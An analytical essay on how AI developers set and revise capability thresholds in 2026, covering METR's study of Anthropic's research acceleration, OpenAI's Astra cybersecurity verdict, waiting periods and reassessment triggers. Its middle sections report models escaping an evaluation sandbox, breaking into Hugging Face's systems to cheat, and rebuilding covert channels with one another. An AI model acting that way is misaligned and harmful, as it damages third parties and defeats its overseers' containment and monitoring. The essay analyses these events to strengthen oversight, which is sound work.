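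Anthropic had also invited METR to study how fast its AI research was moving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR reviewed data on training, computing and unreleased models and interviewed staff. METR published the results on 5 November. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the range at 1.3 to 3.

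The score for one model can't show whether progress has doubled, so METR had to compare a series of models, including unreleased ones. Its figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had given in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer internal models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but was much less sure of this.

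Those estimates allow a rough check against the threshold. Of the extra 0.9 in the rate of progress, AI would have contributed 0.72 and everything else 0.18. Without AI, progress would then have run at 1.18 times the old rate, and AI raised it by a factor of

1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6.

On METR's central figures, the observed pace was just under double the earlier rate and well under double the rate expected without AI. The threshold requires doubling on both comparisons. If the 95% interval for the first comparison is treated as a probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio exceeds 2.

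The 1.9 figure may be too high, because the index covers easily checked tasks, on which AI may be improving unusually fast, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the earlier rate should have been 10% higher, 1.9 falls to about 1.7. But METR also saw signs that AI would soon do more research without human help, so the pace could rise further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who said the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, based on her reading of METR's study and Anthropic's policy rather than on a forecast.

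Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would give other companies a way to speed up too. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

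### Two verdicts in two days

Anthropic made its 10 November announcement to investors in the prospectus for its share sale. The 2 November version had warned only that the company "may imminently meet" the AI research threshold. Zinner points out that Anthropic also removed an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

This is compatible with Anthropic's tentative conclusion a day earlier that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, because version 3.4 counts a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect".

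Suppose a company is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before and forecasts a factor of 2.4 once its next model takes over more of the research. The company meets the threshold because it expects the pace to double, even though its current model hasn't doubled it. In the system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was not close to meeting the threshold the other way, by replacing the whole research staff.

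thezvi nevertheless objects to the verdict on Mythos 5.2. METR's estimate concerned a newer internal model, Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. METR had tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. thezvi considers the models close enough in ability that Anthropic couldn't confidently deny that Mythos 5.2 had the same effect.

Anthropic didn't claim much confidence in the verdict, and a slightly weaker model could fall on the other side of such a narrow margin. Even so, the verdict isn't very informative, because Anthropic's researchers had stronger models to work with, and how fast the company would have progressed with Mythos 5.2 alone is mostly hypothetical. A company accelerates over several generations of models, so a system card for one model is a poor place to judge acceleration.

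The two statements also call for different responses. Once the company has met the threshold, its policy sets out plans for the whole organisation:

- ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-funded attackers
- complete logs of all critical AI development, which AI then searches for threats
- systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous goals
- internal testers who find more ways around its safeguards than outside participants in its bug-bounty programme
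- published reports on all of this, reviewed by at least one independent outsider

None of these depends on what Mythos 5.2 can do. The negative verdict on Mythos 5.2 means only that Anthropic has no reason under this threshold to treat that model differently from its predecessors. If Anthropic's promised analysis shows that the pace had already doubled, it should reconsider both that verdict and the August one. It wouldn't need to run new tests on either set of models, because it already has the data on its rate of progress.

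Anthropic also committed to delaying development as needed if it has developed, or will imminently develop, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained before continuing. The filing is relevant to the first condition because an expected crossing suggests that such a model may be close. On 10 November, Anthropic wrote only that it was evaluating the implications, without saying whether it thought it had a clear enough lead. Later that month, however, it pushed back its new models by six weeks, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*.

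Counting expected progress makes sense for this danger because by the time benchmarks confirm a doubling, the research behind it is already finished, and the next round may be well under way. But an expectation is harder to check than a measurement. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions, and Anthropic didn't tell investors which models it meant, or how fast or when it expected progress.

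### Whether developers move thresholds to avoid them

Critics suspect that developers rewrite thresholds when their models get close to crossing them. Anthropic's timing in 2026 looks bad. It dropped the entry-level research threshold soon after admitting it could barely rule out a crossing, and it now acknowledges that its models may give the significant help that the earlier weapons threshold described. Its revisions in April, May and July each excluded an easier way of reaching a threshold. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal", observes that the definitions have gone from simple statements to more specific ones.

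Anthropic responds that its early thresholds were badly specified, and that the AI research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The confusion between progress and productivity was a real flaw, because few people would want a company's safeguards to depend on its employees' own reports of their productivity.

Timing can't settle this argument. Nobody needs to know exactly what "significantly help" means while models give almost no help, so even an honest developer will discover most of the flaws in a threshold as its models approach it. The direction of the changes is somewhat better evidence, because a developer that only wanted to repair bad definitions should sometimes end up with stricter rules. But if each repair were equally likely to go either way, there would be a one in eight chance that three in a row all made the threshold harder to reach, so the changes of April,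 May and July prove little by themselves. Anthropic had also added thresholds in 2024 and 2025, including one for help to state weapons programmes.

The announcement of 10 November is evidence for Anthropic's side, since a company determined never to reach its threshold would be unlikely to announce that it had. However, a company selling shares can face legal trouble if it hides a known risk from investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that trading was due to begin nine days after the filing. It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's policy, rather than securities law, led it to disclose this.

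### Publishing the verdict under both wordings

A developer that revises a threshold can make the dispute over the change much easier to judge by publishing two verdicts for each current model, one under the old wording and one under the new. If the verdicts match, the revision made no difference to current models, and its motive hardly matters. If they differ, readers can see which models benefited, and the developer has to defend the new wording on its merits.

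Anthropic's August report came close to this for weapons, since it gave the verdict under the new wording and also acknowledged that the models may provide significant uplift. For AI research, the public evidence from autumn 2026 would support something like this:

| Wording | Main evidence | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automates entry-level research work (March 2025) | METR found that AI mostly assisted human researchers | Probably not met, but Anthropic should say |
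| Doubles researchers' productivity (one reading of February 2026) | Staff reported a factor of about 12 | Met if the polls are even roughly right |
| Doubles progress compared with having no AI (the reading excluded in July 2026) | About 1.6 on METR's central figures | Probably not met |
| Observed doubling under version 3.4 | 1.9 times the earlier rate, and about 1.6 times the rate without AI | Probably not met; Cotra disagrees |
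| Expected doubling under version 3.4 | Anthropic's unpublished forecasts | Met, according to Anthropic |

The July revision made less difference than its timing suggests, because METR's central figures fall short of the threshold even under the reading it excluded. The April clarification mattered more, but the reading it excluded was based on very poor evidence. The missing entry-level threshold worries me most, because the evidence is thin and Anthropic had already found it hard in February to rule out that a much weaker model had reached that threshold.

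 Anthropic could resolve that doubt by reporting whether its current internal models would have reached it.

Giving a verdict under both the old and new thresholds takes little extra work when the old evidence is enough. If the revision requires new tests, the developer can run the old and new tests together once, as it would when replacing a faulty test. One full assessment under both wordings would show what the revision changed, and the developer could then drop the old threshold unless the verdicts differed.

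A developer could still choose a convenient interpretation of the old wording, especially if it was vague, and readers can't check either verdict when the evidence is redacted. An outside reviewer with access to the private data should therefore give both verdicts too, as METR could have done for the July models. Until then, the developer should keep the safeguards that the stricter verdict requires.

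## Re-assessment during training, before internal use and after incidents

Whichever threshold a developer uses, an assessment made only before public release can come too late. A model can do harm during training or testing, and staff may use it for months before any customer does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's coding agents progressed from writing short snippets to writing and editing whole files on their own. A model with that much access could do damage even if it were never released.

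A model poses more danger when it has tools. During pretraining it only predicts text, but during reinforcement learning it may run code or access a network. OpenAI regarded its internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs as its highest-risk work, because they can combine a very capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access.

Suppose a developer trains a model with reinforcement learning for 90 days and then spends three weeks on a full assessment. If the model crosses the threshold on day 10, the developer finds out on day 111. If the developer instead runs a two-day screening test on a new checkpoint every week, it gets a warning within nine days of the crossing. The longest delay is the interval between tests plus the time each test takes, provided the test can detect the crossing. It might not, since an unfinished model may fail a task only because it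 hasn't yet learned to follow instructions well.

Companies should also screen a model before each increase in access, such as the first training run with tools or the first day staff can use the model. The law that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for would also require an assessment at the start of training. There is no model to test at that point, so the company can only forecast from the previous model's results and check that its training environment could contain a more capable one.

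### How OpenAI reached its verdict on Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 shows how an assessment can affect development before release.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, and paused work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
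| 28 August | Restarted a large run for future versions of Astra under stricter requirements |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra had reached Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra with limits on its cybersecurity abilities |

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. The pause on 7 August implies that some work with Astra had been running under weaker security than OpenAI wanted for such a model. If OpenAI had waited until just before the release to assess Astra, that work could have continued for almost four more weeks.

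The August announcement relied on a few days of internal tests and on expert opinion, and OpenAI gave no scores with it. The September verdict rested on more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On that test, Astra succeeded much more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led exercises, it produced working attacks on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system.

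A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The published evidence mostly concerns the first condition, and no test covers "many" such systems, so OpenAI had to decide that success against a browser and an operating system was enough. That seems reasonable, because developers work hard to protect both.

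### What "cannot rule out" changes

Under OpenAI's approach, a developer applies safeguards by default and needs good evidence to do without them, rather than adding them only after proving that a model is dangerous.

The difference matters most for middling results. On the invented developer's 100 hacking tasks, a score of 59 or more would show with 95% confidence that the model's true success rate is above the 50% threshold, and a score of 41 or less would show that it is below. A score from 42 to 58 would show neither. If the model scored 55, the developer would release it under the first approach and add safeguards under the second. With only 25 tasks, the inconclusive range widens to 32–68%. As with an equivalence test, the developer therefore has a reason to use more tasks.

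These limits account only for chance. A model that scored 38 with a poor scaffold might still be dangerous, so experts may be right to say they can't rule out a capability even when the score looks safe.

The approach could also become an excuse to stop investigating. If a company announces that it can't rule out a danger and then stops testing, nobody learns what the model can do, and the warning means less each time the company repeats it. OpenAI avoided this by continuing to test. The confirmation on 1 September seems to have changed little inside the company, because OpenAI had been tightening its controls for more than three weeks and had already restarted the large run.

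### What the Hugging Face intrusion revealed

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CSIS, the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Astra was not involved. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the model that escaped as unreleased, so an assessment just before its release would have come too late.

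Planned tests measure whether a model can solve the tasks testers give it. The intrusion showed that OpenAI's models could combine their skills against a real company's defences, and would do so without being told to attack that company. It also showed that OpenAI's test environment failed to contain them.

This is strong evidence of capability, and it bears directly on the second condition for Critical. It isn't conclusive, because people can disagree about whether Hugging Face's systems were "hardened" or the attack was "novel". But a developer in this position should reopen its finding of "not Critical" for every model involved, because fixing the environment removes one way out but leaves the models no less capable.

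Incidents can reveal behaviour too rare for a planned test to catch. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model tries to break out in one run out of every 1,000, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing this at least once in *n* runs is

1 − 0.999^*n*.

If a model attempts a behavior in one of every 1,000 runs, a planned test with 50 runs would catch it about 5% of the time, while 1,000 ordinary training runs would produce at least one case 63% of the time. If testers see no attempts in 50 runs, the true rate could still be almost 6%.

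OpenAI had a warning weeks before the attack, according to a timeline cited by CSIS. Models in training were given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they coordinated with each other to cheat. OpenAI noticed after this caused an outage, repaired the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days, the agents had re-created their means of communication, which they later used during the intrusion. OpenAI treated the first episode as a fault in its systems, but it was also evidence about the models. A short assessment of what they could do together might have led to stronger containment before the attack. Under the EU's Code of Practice, serious incidents and near misses are possible grounds for reassessment, so companies have good reason to treat such episodes as evidence about their models.

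### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It now requires stronger isolation for code that models write and more evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Before the incident, OpenAI didn't monitor every training run and evaluation in which models used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August, it extended this monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

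OpenAI also built a new test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had gone wrong. The test gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of its public version, tried to attack them 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

This is a good way to use an incident, but the new test measures willingness more than ability. Astra is the better hacker of the two, so its result doesn't show that it is less capable of causing a similar incident. It might also have recognised the situation as a test. A developer needs to track both willingness and ability, because a model that rarely misbehaves can still do great harm if it is very capable.

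OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the intrusion. If so, the models were more dangerous inside the company than they would have been with ordinary customers. Safety testers often need a model without its safeguards, so the test environment has to provide the missing protection.

Meta has had this problem too. According to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), Meta disclosed in August that a model still in development had hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured its environment. More testing therefore brings some risk. OpenAI has promised to recommend security controls to outside testers, and a developer should insist on such controls before anyone runs a high-risk assessment for it.

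### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Amodei (30 November 2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies need to slow down enough to develop the technology safely, though he considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. One of his concerns is "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will try out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic won't use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable, but staff can still use it for security and safety research once the company has cleared it for internal use. The wait gives human researchers time to study the model.

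Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period for all frontier developers, initially 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

A fixed wait has a practical advantage over Anthropic's other rules because it applies whether or not the model has passed the company's AI research threshold, and it comes before the risky use begins. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of a risky internal model lets staff use the model before the analysis is published.

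How much testing fits into the wait depends on how quickly the results are clear:

| Work | Time needed | Fits in 14 days? | Fits in 60 to 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated screening | Days | Yes | Yes |
| Expert tests of one bottleneck | A few days to a couple of weeks, longer with follow-up | If nothing unexpected turns up | Yes |
| Confirming a suspected Critical level, as with Astra | 25 days after the first announcement | No | Yes |
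| A study like METR's of Anthropic's research pace | 78 days | No | Only near the upper end |
| Threat simulation with recruited participants | No standard length | Very unlikely | Perhaps, with preparation in advance |

Fourteen days is long enough to find a reason for concern but often too short to resolve it. Outside evaluators would have only six days for testing if they needed four to set up and four to write their report. They should therefore get access on the first day, and preferably try their tests on a late checkpoint before training ends.

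A waiting period also does not guarantee thorough testing, since Anthropic could run few tests during those 14 days and still keep its promise. A better rule would set 14 days as the minimum and end the wait only when the assessment is complete and the company has dealt with the findings.

### How much the wait would slow research

If a company finishes four models a year that advance the frontier, a 14-day wait after each would keep its newest model out of capability research for 56 days a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would do so for 240 to 360 days, so researchers would spend most of the year working with an older model.

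Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty. The estimates for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Under his proposal, a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, unless the law compared each new model with the last one that had gone through the wait.

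By the same method, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run has an effect of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Other research continues during the delay, so it slows the arrival of dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. The delay is useful mainly for what Anthropic does with the time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is moving technical staff to safety work and setting up computing systems that better protect its model weights.

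Outsiders would find it hard to check whether Anthropic keeps to the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research. This objection is fair, because some work is both. Better detection of cheating in training, for example, can make a model safer and more useful. Independent evaluators working inside the company could check its usage records, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that companies have given them the full employee-like access they promised. At a minimum, Anthropic could publish the start and end dates of each wait and a list of the exceptions it allowed.

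### Which outside events should count as triggers

A developer should repeat capability tests when an event outside its control is evidence that a model can do more than the last assessment found. If the event only changes how much harm the model's known abilities could cause, the developer may only need to review its safeguards and risk judgement.

| Event | What it changes | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
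| The model carries out a real attack, or nearly does | Evidence about capability | A full assessment for that danger |
| A user achieves something that earlier tests suggested the model couldn't do | Evidence about capability | The old tests, with the user's methods |
| A similar model from another company causes an incident | Weaker evidence about capability | A targeted test of the same ability |
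| More people misuse an ability the developer already knew about | Risk only | The risk judgement and monitoring |
| Somebody finds a way around the safeguards | Usually risk only | Tests of the safeguards |
| Somebody steals the weights | Risk only | The risk judgement, now assuming that attackers can retrain the model |
| A rival releases a more capable model | Risk only, in most cases | The comparison with other available tools |

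After a safeguard fails, the developer has to run the capability tests again if it tested only a version of the model that refused dangerous requests. If it tested a version that complied, its estimate of the model's ability still stands, and it can concentrate on repairing the safeguard. Tech Trenches mentions that Anthropic decided to hold some newer models back from general release until its misuse classifiers improve. That decision is a response to this sort of risk, though better classifiers won't make the models any less capable.

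Developers need to investigate new patterns of misuse before they can classify them. If criminals start using a model to write fraudulent emails in ten more languages, they may have discovered an ability that everyone else already knew about. If an amateur uses it to break into a company after tests found that amateurs couldn't, the tests missed something. Developers should ask what the user accomplished and how much of it the model did, because the number of reports is weak evidence of either.

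A rival's release is the most ambiguous reason to re-assess a model. CSIS recommends measuring how much risk a model adds beyond the tools attackers already have. By that measure, a stronger rival makes the developer's own model look less dangerous, although the model hasn't changed and the public now faces more risk overall. The developer should update the comparison but keep its absolute threshold. The release is also a reason to review the rival's published methods, since a new technique might raise the scores of the developer's own models.

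### Whether frequent checks slow safety work

Safety researchers need access to the newest models too. They can't test whether a monitoring system works on a model they aren't allowed to run, and they may need several attempts to correct dangerous behaviour in training. If every checkpoint has to pass a full assessment before researchers can use it, the company could be less prepared for its next model.

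OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still on hold. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring a workload adds about 20% to the computation it uses. A safety team with a fixed computing budget could therefore run only about 83 experiments where it used to run 100. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the limits on Astra also prevent some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own weaknesses.

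But skipping checks can slow safety work even more. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had to stop a large part of its research at once and review each kind of work before restarting it. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which suggests the shutdown had interrupted this work too. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, which the company said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A weekly screening test would have been much less disruptive than either pause, although nobody can show it would have prevented them.

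The objection is convincing against full assessments at every checkpoint, but much weaker against automated screening, which can run on a saved checkpoint while training continues. Training needs to stop only if the result reaches the alert level. Even then, safety researchers could keep working with the model in a strictly isolated environment, much as Anthropic allows during its 14-day wait. Someone outside the research teams should approve each exception, because a team that wants to keep using the newest model has a reason to describe its work as safety research.
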